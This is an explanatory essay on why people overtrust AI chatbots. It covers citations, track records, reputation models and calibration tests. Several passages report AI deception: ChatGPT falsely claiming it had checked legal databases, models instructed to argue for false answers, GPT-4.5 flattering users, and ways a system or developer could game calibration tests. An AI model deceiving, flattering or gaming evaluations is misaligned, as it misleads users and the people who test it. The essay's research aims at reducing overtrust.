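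Later research suggests that the form of a warning matters. *U-Lens* (2026) cites several studies in which verbal expressions of uncertainty changed people's trust, reliance or performance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared warnings attached to different parts of an answer. Marking uncertainty in individual pieces of generated text made people agree with the AI more. Marking it in the relations between things the answer described did not make them agree more often, but they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, perhaps because they felt the system had already done the checking. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedge helped because it led people to other sources, so a more detailed display could do harm if it keeps people from looking.

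### Citations that nobody opens

A citation seems to be a better sign of competence than a confident tone, because readers can check it. A scholar who cites a paper that does not support her claim risks embarrassment when a colleague reads that paper. Citations could therefore separate good advisors from bad ones, but only if somebody checks them.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people type in ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote the answers in March 2024. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, while others got pages the system had found for earlier participants' questions, so a question about the moon might come with a link about mortgages.

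Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This difference suggests some participants noticed that the random citations did not match the answers.

Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. They gave those answers lower trust ratings. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, because participants chose what to check and may have picked answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues expected the lower ratings because they see checking as a symptom of distrust. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant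 difference).

The researchers added even the relevant citations after ChatGPT had written an answer, by searching Google with its text and attaching the top results. Those pages were probably about the right subject, but nobody had confirmed that they supported the answer. A reader who saw only a sensible web address would have learned very little about whether the answer was true. Joe Riley read some of the papers that Perplexity cited, but he lacked the training to see what David Bond saw at once.

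Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between the sources people thought they had used and the ones they had opened. Participants said that reading the linked sources themselves had influenced them for 64% to 72% of the answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained assuming that the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

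Under the surveyors' formula, if clients check only one claim in ten, an incompetent surveyor will avoid sounding sure only if she would lose more than 20 times as much from being exposed as she gains from seeming confident. A chatbot has nothing comparable to lose, and readers who only glance at a web address will catch few mistakes. Citations are useful to readers who open them, but their presence alone is a poor reason to believe an answer.

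### What each experiment measured

Finding that a feature raises trust does not show whether it improves or worsens people's judgements. Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted each answer but did not check whether the answers were right. If relevant citations tend to accompany right answers, the extra trust they produced may have been justified. The other experiments compared people's reactions to right and wrong answers, in different ways.

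| Experiment | AI system | Measured general trust? | Measured telling right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes, from estimates of accuracy |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes, from trust in right and wrong answers |
| Fregosi and colleagues | A script | No, only perceived usefulness | Yes, from final answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Copilot in Bing, 2023 | Yes | Yes, from final answers |
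| Ding and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Yes | No |

All the language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so these results do not show how well people judge the models of 2026. People's reactions to a confident tone or a long answer have probably changed less than the models have, but the effects of those reactions change as models become more accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who believes everything it writes is wrong only 5% of the time. That person also gets little practice at noticing mistakes, and may stop checking.

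### Magnus's argument that the usual methods fail

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), considers five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that none works well for chatbots. He does not claim this proves that nobody should ever trust a chatbot, since there may be other ways, and people can combine several.

People often believe a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. In 2023, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

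The results from Steyvers and colleagues partly answer this. A language model's internal probabilities were higher for right answers than for wrong ones about three times out of four. That is far less reliable than a good reference book, but better than one would expect if the model's output had no connection to the facts. Chatbots that search the web, such as Perplexity, can also consult sources, which ChatGPT could not do for the lawyers. Neither point makes a chatbot an authority, but both suggest that an answer can carry evidence of its own accuracy if the developer finds a way to show it.

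Magnus's point about style is the most secure. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so readers can treat fluency in a subject's language as a sign of knowledge. A language model learns to imitate expert writing whether or not the content is true, so its fluency is not a reliable sign. In Spence's terms, writing like a physicist worked as a signal because it was very hard for people without training, but it is easy for a chatbot. The experiments on length and on explanations show that readers have not fully adjusted to this change.

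Readers can also check whether an answer is plausible. Magnus thinks this helps them reject absurd answers but gives them little reason to accept sensible ones, because a chatbot does not separate guesses from assertions as an honest writer would. His example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. ChatGPT once wrote that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of those names are wrong without knowing what the thesis is.

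The experiments support him, though plausibility is a better guide for people who know more. Fan and colleagues' participants trusted right answers much more than wrong ones when they relied on their own knowledge, and Fregosi and colleagues' participants mostly resisted bad advice when they had already solved the puzzle. But the laypeople in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could not improve on the models' answers, and people often consult chatbots on subjects they know little about.

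Someone who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part before trusting it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", although here that word means agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. This test works for human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. A chatbot's competence is much less even. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about his obscure thesis at the start of a conversation, it said it had no information. When he instead began with a related, better-known argument, it answered well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. The good answer made the bad ones more likely and would also have made them more believable. None of the five experiments in the table tested this method.

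The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He seems too pessimistic here, since Kalai and colleagues got rid of most of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by having it answer twice and abstain if the answers differed. A patient can do something similar by asking the same question in two separate conversations. This will catch an answer the model makes up on the spot, but it will miss a mistake the model repeats every time or shares with other models.

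Magnus also asks why anyone who plans to consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI, who searched the internet for 93% of the questions, did better than people who saw the AI's unhedged answers. The chatbot would probably have been worth consulting if it had been right more than about 75% of the time. But a user cannot tell from an answer's tone, length or citations whether the system is that accurate on her kind of question.

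## What audiences learn from an advisor's track record

A patient who cannot judge a chatbot by its tone, length or citations could still judge it by its past answers, if she knew which were right. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have. Judging an advisor this way requires *ground-truth feedback*, which means learning the correct answer after acting on the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot when the last train leaves gets this feedback at the station the same evening. If she asks whether a vitamin prevents dementia, she may wait thirty years, and even then one person's health would hardly settle the question.

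### How many checked answers it takes

Suppose a system answers some kind of question correctly either 90% or 70% of the time, and a user starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each answer she checks and finds right multiplies the odds that she has the 90% system by 9/7. Each mistake she finds divides those odds by three, because the 90% system makes a third as many, so one mistake outweighs four right answers.

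If the system really is right 90% of the time, she will need about 25 checked answers to become 95% sure of it. This is only an average. An unbroken run of 12 right answers would be enough, while 22 right answers and 3 mistakes would leave her at 90%. In general, the number of checks needed to tell a system with accuracy *g* from one with accuracy *b* is roughly

$$\frac{\ln 19}{g \ln\frac{g}{b} + (1-g)\ln\frac{1-g}{1-b}}$$

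The 19 comes from 95% certainty, which is odds of 19 to 1, and the denominator is the average amount of evidence in one checked answer.

| Real accuracy | Accuracy to rule out | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 70% | 25 |
| 99% | 95% | 119 |
| 90% | 85% | 270 |

A few checks are enough to expose an advisor who guesses, but small differences in accuracy take many more checks to detect, even when they matter. A system that gets 5% of drug doses wrong makes five times as many mistakes as one that gets 1% wrong, yet a patient would have to check about 120 doses to tell them apart.

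Someone who has asked an advisor a thousand questions and checked none of the answers should be as unsure of the advisor's competence as when she started, apart from what she can infer from how plausible the answers were.

Checking a system's answers badly can be worse than not checking them. Suppose the user misses half of the system's mistakes and counts them as right answers. A system that is right 70% of the time will then seem to be right 85% of the time, which is closer to what she would expect from a 90% system than from a 70% one. After about 60 answers, she will typically be 95% sure that she has the 90% system, and further experience will make her more confident. She could avoid this if she knew how many mistakes she was missing, but she would need more than twice as many answers to recognise a good system.

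### Trusting an assistant that has been wrong four times

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a much shorter record to learn from. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants got only about half the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

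In the first experiment, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, advised 123 psychology students. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one where students were unsure of their own answer. The model always argued against that answer, and the model was right for about half of the students.

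A second experiment, with 128 other students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The table shows how many students ended up agreeing with the assistant on the fifth question.

| Assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. The share of students persuaded in the middle group did not differ reliably from the share in either of the other groups. The assistant that had been wrong in all four attempts still persuaded 61% of students, which is high for that record. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were.

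An ideal learner who began with no idea how reliable the assistant was would expect its fifth answer to be right 83% of the time if all four earlier answers were right, 50% if two were and 17% if none were. She should switch to its answer in the first case and keep her own in the other two.

The students may have started with a better opinion of the assistant than this, though their own ratings do not fit that explanation well. A student who trusted it as much as if she had already checked eight of its answers and found them all right would still give it a 64% chance of being right after the four mistakes, and could reasonably follow it on a question she was unsure about. But students who had seen it fail four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Many of them apparently followed an advisor they did not trust, perhaps because its arguments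 on the fifth question convinced them.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how easily it persuaded students. Those who had heard four false claims were just as easy to persuade on the fifth question. Students did estimate that the assistant with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the other assistants, and they resisted some false claims. In their first conversation, the assistant persuaded 88% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough of some answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

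The design also removed a clue that people often have, which is how often an advisor agrees with them. Each student had confidently given two right and two wrong answers to the first four questions, and the assistant agreed with two of the four in every group. A student who judged it by agreement could therefore have learned nothing, however well she reasoned. In two earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss, people did learn without feedback which human advisors were better. In one of them, people had to guess the dates of historical events, and an advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is easy to dismiss. Bad advisors are harder to spot when there are only two possible answers and a fluent argument for either.

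People may even grow more confident in an advisor simply by using it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan imaginary events such as a camping trip. In a study of 300 participants, those randomly assigned to receive advice from an AI system became more confident in both the system and themselves. Because the events were imaginary, they could not have learned whether the advice worked. In a related study of 200 people, Colombatto and colleagues deliberately removed a key step from each piece of GPT-4's advice. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, since participants could see that the advice was mostly sensible. But people who count every unchecked answer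 as a success make the same mistake as the philosophy student.

### Static hints and human advisors

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, something other than feedback could have caused the difference between their results. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made students harder to mislead on the fifth question by choosing the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Half of the students talked to GPT-4.5, and the others saw only a one-message hint naming one answer as correct.

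| Form of advice | Feedback? | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students used the assistant's record only when they had feedback. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people in conversation, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

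Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, but on the main measure the effect of a good record did not differ significantly between the two. Students may therefore have learned whether to believe the assistant without forming any personal bond with it.

Jones and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that people's trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". But in the third experiment, after giving four right answers, the assistant talked 67% of students out of a correct belief when they had received feedback confirming those answers, compared with 38% when they had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that confirmed successes can also increase trust when people are otherwise sure of themselves.

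The fourth experiment compared language models with people as advisors. The 263 decision-makers were American adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant. Both kinds of advisor were told to defend a particular answer. The advisor had been right on either all or half of the first four questions, and the decision-maker felt sure about the fifth.

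| Advisor | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A good record helped GPT-5 a great deal but made no significant difference for the human advisors. GPT-5 was also more persuasive than the human advisors in the first conversation, before anyone had a record.

This does not show that people trust chatbots more than human experts, because the human advisors had no special knowledge and often argued badly even when they were defending the truth. In conversations where they defended the truth, they made false statements 35% of the time, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One advisor claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A listener who hears a poor argument for an answer that turns out to be right may reasonably think the advisor was lucky. Jones and colleagues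 also suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so see its past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour.

The percentages in these experiments are poor estimates of how often people believe a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. An ordinary chatbot would not get four questions wrong in a row when it could have answered them correctly, and it does not usually try to persuade people of something false, so its mistakes might be less convincing. But the instructions to argue for a wrong answer sometimes made the model less convincing. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, so it reaches half of its ten-day size on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. A model may not have this difficulty when the mistake is its own.

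The sessions were also short, and participants earned nothing for right answers. Someone who uses a chatbot for months, with money or health at stake, might learn more than these students did. But she might get less feedback than the students who learned the right answer within minutes of each conversation. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger, because the difference appeared both between the first two experiments and in the third.

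### Building a reputation in order to spend it

Even an audience that checks every answer can be deceived, because a good record is evidence of merit only if an advisor without merit would probably have had a worse one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an advisor who may be a friend or an enemy. An advisor who has become credible by providing accurate and valuable information sometimes does best to exploit that reputation by deceiving the audience.

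A good track record can make lying profitable. Suppose a financial adviser earns $2,000 a year from a client who trusts him, and he values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Keeping her trust forever is worth $2,000/(1 − 0.9), or $20,000, to him. In the first year, she would stake only $5,000 on his word, so he has no reason to cheat. After ten good years, his record has persuaded her to stake $50,000, and a lie that brought him half of that, $25,000, would be worth more than her future business.

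She learned very little about his honesty from ten years of checking. If every dishonest adviser waits until the stakes are high, honest and dishonest advisers have identical records until then, so accurate reports don't change the odds that an adviser is honest. If instead one in ten of the remaining dishonest advisers loses patience and cheats each year, ten good years multiply those odds by about 2.9, which would raise an initial 50% probability of honesty to only 74%.

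A quack can do something similar without lying. A self-styled market expert could correctly answer a hundred textbook questions about how bonds work and then predict next year's interest rates. The hundred answers are no evidence that he can predict rates, because someone who can't would have answered them just as well.

The client in this example would know when the adviser had cheated her. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to insiders and market gurus whose private information is sometimes wrong. When a guru's tip fails, the public cannot tell whether he lied or made an honest mistake, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever fully finding them out.

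Suppose an honest guru's tips are right 70% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but says the opposite of what he believes one time in five, when he can profit from it, so his tips are right 62% of the time. Each failed tip lowers the odds that a guru is honest by only about a fifth, and each successful one raises them by about an eighth. An investor who starts at even odds would need roughly 200 checked tips to become 95% sure that this guru was an opportunist. At one tip a week, that would take almost four years, whereas a single failed tip would be enough if honest gurus were always right.

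The opportunist could last longer by telling the truth for a while whenever his reputation fell. A less accurate guru could also hide deception more easily, so a competent advisor who wants to be trusted has a reason to avoid fields where even honest experts are often wrong.

Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues had the same difficulty. After the assistant had been wrong four times, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that it had been instructed to mislead them at 5.9. They could hardly distinguish the two explanations, though only the second was correct. Chatbots are known to make mistakes, so if a company told its shopping assistant to recommend overpriced products, customers who noticed a bad recommendation could easily mistake it for an error.

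### Advice that prevents its own checking

Following advice can prevent people from finding out that it was wrong. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about 100 combinations of drugs. It tells her that 50 are safe and warns her against the other 50, 20 of which are also safe. She takes only the combinations it approved, and one makes her ill. In her experience, the chatbot was right 49 times out of 50, or 98% of the time. Its accuracy across all 100 was 79%, but she can't see the 20 mistaken warnings because she never took those combinations.

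The chatbot need not intend any of this, but an advisor who cares about reputation may exploit it. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives the example of an advisor who tells an investor not to back a start-up. If nobody funds it, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Similarly, a film critic can keep readers away from a film by an unknown director, and a referee can keep a paper out of a journal.

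The expert does not know her own ability and wants only to be thought competent, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model. But in this model, the more the audience believes in a project after her report, the more it learns about how good the project really was.

For example, suppose everyone thinks a start-up has a 40% chance of success. Good experts are right about start-ups 90% of the time and bad ones 60%, and an expert has a 50% chance of being good. Investors will back any start-up with at least a 20% chance. This expert's evidence is favourable, which raises the chance of success to 67%. If investors take her reports at face value, she faces the following choice.

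| Report | What happens | Her expected reputation |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" | Investors try it and see the result | 47% |
| "Don't invest" | Investors put the chance of success at 18% and stay away | 53% |

The advisor does better by advising against a start-up that she expects to succeed. If the result became known regardless of her advice, lying would give her an expected reputation of only 33%, so she would tell the truth. Investors who understand her incentives therefore cannot assume that "don't invest" reflects what she believes.

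A less reputable expert can be more credible here. Suppose another expert has only a 20% chance of being good. If she says "don't invest", investors lower their estimate only to 26%, because they have little trust in her. Some of them still back the start-up, so everyone learns whether it was a good investment. Since she cannot prevent this, she does better to report favourable evidence honestly (18% against 15%). Camara and Dupuis prove that for some prior beliefs a highly reputed expert cannot communicate credibly while a less reputed one can. They call this the "Guru Effect", but it differs from Sperber's effect of the same name because nobody here finds the expert obscure or overrates what she says.

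The result holds only if the audience is fairly pessimistic and never learns the outcome of a project it rejects. If buyers post reviews or other experts make their own recommendations, the audience can learn the truth in other ways, so the expert has less to gain from discouraging the audience. Newcomers are likely to suffer most, because experts will tend to favour products from well-established firms.

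Experts can also avoid a test by withholding a recommendation that a client needs. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models a project that can go ahead only if an expert certifies it, and whose success also depends on the client's effort. The expert cares about the client's gains, but her income from routine work depends on her reputation. She dislikes uncertainty about that income, and staying silent leaves her reputation unchanged.

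A lower set-up cost leads the expert to certify more projects, or at worst makes no difference. But if effort becomes easier for clients, she may certify fewer, because clients work harder and a failure is then more likely to mean that she misjudged the project. Suppose that good experts' favourable assessments are right 90% of the time and bad experts' 60%, and that the expert's reputation, the probability that clients assign to her being good, starts at 50%. A success raises it to 60% however hard the client worked. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers her reputation to 44%. If the client works hard enough to make that chance 80%, a failure lowers it to 35%.

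Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the greater risk can make the expert stop certifying projects, so clients gain nothing from their lower costs and the public learns nothing about her. They stress that this is possible rather than usual. It happens only if the expert cares enough about her income and dislikes risk enough.

Even when people act on advice, their actions may not show others whether it was good. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) models a financial expert whose reputation depends on how traders respond to his reports. Each trader reads the latest report and may also see private evidence of the expert's ability. If traders act on that evidence, the market can learn from their trades whether the expert is any good.

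The process can break down when traders read the expert's report before the dealer who sets prices does. If the expert already has a high reputation and his past reports have not pointed clearly in one direction, traders follow the new report even when their own evidence suggests he is a quack. Their trades then contain no information about his ability. A quack can keep his reputation by reporting as a good expert would, and every new trader sees others following him. Rudiger and Vigier call this a *reputational cascade*.

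The market almost always starts learning about the expert again eventually. Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and a long run of favourable reports has pushed the price to $95. A trader with evidence that the expert is a quack thinks the reports were worthless and the asset is worth about $50 on average. That is so far below the price that he sells regardless of the latest report, and learning resumes. But the quack may have distorted prices for a long time by then.

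### When a record expires

Most of these models assume that an advisor's competence stays the same while the audience learns about it. For an AI system, this assumption can suddenly fail, because a developer may replace the model behind a familiar name or a user may start asking a different kind of question. The system's track record then partly reflects the competence of a different model, or competence at a different skill.

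The more an update changes an AI system, the less users can learn from its earlier record. Suppose that 25 checked answers have made a user 95% sure that her system is right 90% of the time rather than 70%. The system is then updated, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the update changed everything, which would put her back at even odds. Her confidence should fall to about 82%. If she is certain that everything has changed, it should fall to 50%. If updates that change everything come so often that she can check only five answers between them, she can never be more than 78% sure that her system is right 90% of the time.

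An advisor's record on one kind of question can justify only limited confidence in its answers to another kind, however long the record is. Suppose a system that is good with drug doses has a 70% chance of also being good at diagnosis. A patient who has checked a thousand of its doses and found nearly all of them right may be practically certain that it is good with doses, but she should still be no more than 70% confident that it is good at diagnosis.

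OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to use GPT-5, which behaved differently. GPT-4.5 sometimes backed down while defending a false answer, but the language models almost never did so while defending a true one (once in 1,467 conversations across all four experiments). Someone who had argued with GPT-4.5 long enough could have learned that when it backed down, its original answer was probably wrong. That lesson would not have helped with GPT-5, which never backed down in its 702 conversations. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. The participants were also different, so the change of model may not explain all of this.

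The reliability of answers to obscure factual questions can similarly change from one model to the next. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, about 21% of the answers o4-mini gave were right, compared with about 43% for the later GPT-5-mini, which guessed less. A user who had learned from o4-mini how far to trust an answer would have been too sceptical of GPT-5-mini's answers.

The experiments with feedback show how people can overtrust an advisor whose record no longer reflects its reliability. In the first, an assistant that had been right four times then defended a false answer to some students, and 96% of them accepted it. In the third, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. These students had no warning, much like users whose chatbot changes without notice, and relying on a perfect record was not foolish. Jones and colleagues did not test whether people would have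 discounted the record if they had known that the advisor had changed. But if people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, they may be slow to discount a machine's record.

An outdated track record can also cause underreliance. Suppose a programmer finds the bug in a piece of code 75% of the time on her own. She tried a chatbot that found it 60% of the time, and rightly stopped using it. A later version finds it 90% of the time. By ignoring the new version, she loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, as much as she would have lost by following the old one.

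The programmer's mistake may also last longer, because she has stopped asking the system questions and so never sees the successes that would change her mind. A user who trusts a declining system keeps asking it questions and will notice more failures if she gets any feedback.

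## Tests, design choices and rules that reduce overtrust

Few users will check enough of a chatbot's answers to know how good it is, but they could rely on tests that somebody else has run. An obvious one is calibration, which checks whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Statisticians have long judged weather forecasters this way, but they have found that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the weather.

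### How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could be calibrated by saying 30% every day, as long as she knew that average and it stayed the same.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing how the weather works. If she picks her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies over enough forecasts, whatever the weather does. She has to randomise because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict her forecast could make it rain whenever she was about to say less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least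 50 percentage points. If she randomises, the opponent may know her method but not what she will say today.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method for keeping forecasts calibrated. The forecaster uses only round figures, such as multiples of 10%, and keeps a record for each one. Suppose she has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 10 of them, 2 more than forecast. She has also said 50% on 20 days and it rained on 6, 4 fewer than forecast. Today she says 40% with probability two-thirds and 50% with probability one-third. If it rains, her record for 40% gets worse and her record for 50% gets better. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. She chooses the probabilities so that the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in either case. In the long run, a slight variant of this method keeps her average error to 5 percentage points, half the distance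 between neighbouring forecasts.

She never predicts anything, and only corrects her past record. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting".

Hart (2022) explains in *Calibrated Forecasts* why such a method must exist. If the forecaster knew how her opponent chose the weather, she could announce the true probability each day, rounded to the nearest figure she uses, and would be calibrated. So she has a good reply to every strategy he might use. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that works against all of them. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected average error of at most 10 points. He also reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

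### What calibration leaves out

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the weakness of the calibration test. In a town where it rains every other day, one forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score* separates them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. It is the sum of two parts:

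$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}$$

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often it rained on the days given that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was on days given the same forecast. It is zero if those days were all wet or all dry.

| Forecast before wet days / dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
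|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the middle row is badly calibrated but knows exactly which days will be wet. Anyone who noticed that it always rains when she says 75% could correct her figures, whereas nobody could learn anything useful from the constant 50%. Foster and Hart prove that, in general, replacing each forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast eventually lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

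The same problem arises with chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 of 100 questions about medicines correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The second gives 80 answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 20%, and 4 of those are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.16 and the second 0.07 (lower is better). Now suppose a patient can ask a pharmacist about 20 of the questions, and the pharmacist is right 90% of the time. With the second chatbot, she can ask about the 20 low-confidence questions and end up with about 94 right answers. With the first, she has to choose 20 at random and ends up with about 82.

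A chatbot that is calibrated overall can also be badly miscalibrated on a particular subject. If it answers 95% of geography questions correctly but only 45% of questions about drug interactions, it can pass a calibration test with equal numbers of both by claiming 70% confidence in every answer. Testing each subject separately would reveal the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues mention *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases, as a promising way to estimate a language model's uncertainty.

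Calibration is still useful, because it lets people act on a stated probability without first studying the forecaster. A traveller in a strange city with calibrated forecasts can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, or above 70% if she is less bothered by getting wet. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose sales forecasts were not calibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the buyers stopped adjusting.

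Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that this benefit holds whatever the stakes, as long as the possible gains and losses are limited. In the long run, someone who acts on calibrated probabilities could not have done better by consistently reading "70%" as some other number. But the decision can affect which of two calibrated forecasters is more useful. They construct a case in which one forecaster does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on a different standard score. A hospital choosing between two calibrated systems should therefore score them by the consequences of its own mistakes.

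### Tests that are harder to fool

Other tests of a lone forecaster have the same weakness. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes Alvaro Sandroni's result that an ignorant forecaster who randomises cleverly can pass any test that a true expert is sure to pass, unless the tester can assume something about how the outcomes arise. Some researchers avoid this result by assuming the outcomes follow one of a limited set of patterns, and others by assuming the ignorant forecaster has limited computing power.

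Another option is to compare two forecasters who predict the same events. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed comparing how much probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose an expert weather forecaster gives a 90% chance to what happens on 18 days out of 20 and a 10% chance to what happens on the other two, while a rival always says 50%. The expert's predictions made the actual weather about 1,600 times as probable as the rival's did. According to Kavaler and Smorodinsky, Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the test identifies her unless the other, even if ignorant, makes nearly the same forecasts.

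Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead check calibration on the days when the two forecasters give a particular pair of forecasts. In the town where it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50% fails at once, because it rains every time her rival says 100%.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky devised a test for comparing two forecasters that never favours the wrong one when the other has the true probabilities. But it is sometimes inconclusive and may need an endless series of forecasts. Comparisons also only rank the candidates, so the winner may still be incompetent.

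A tester can also offer a forecaster a contract with payments that depend on the outcomes and see whether she accepts, instead of giving her a test to pass, as in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023). Accepting the contract is a costly signal, like the roofer's promise of free repairs. The method works only if there is a contract that an informed forecaster would accept and an uninformed one would refuse.

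A developer could make an AI advisor state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, then advertise its calibration. This seems a more likely problem than the trick that Foster and Vohra discovered, which requires the forecaster to learn the outcome after each forecast and adjust the next one. A fixed model taking a test does not do this. Testers can guard against the developer's tactic by publishing Brier scores for several systems on the same questions, subject by subject.

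### Warnings, highlights and hints

A good test can help people choose which system to use, but they still have to decide whether to follow each answer. Designers have tried to help by changing how the advice looks. A change that stops people accepting wrong advice can still fail, because it may also stop them accepting right advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 participants. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in each of two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written by the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with highlighting on words the model had generated with less confidence. A fourth group saw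 an argument for an answer that did not state the answer itself.

The researchers made the advice correct on about half of the logic questions. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
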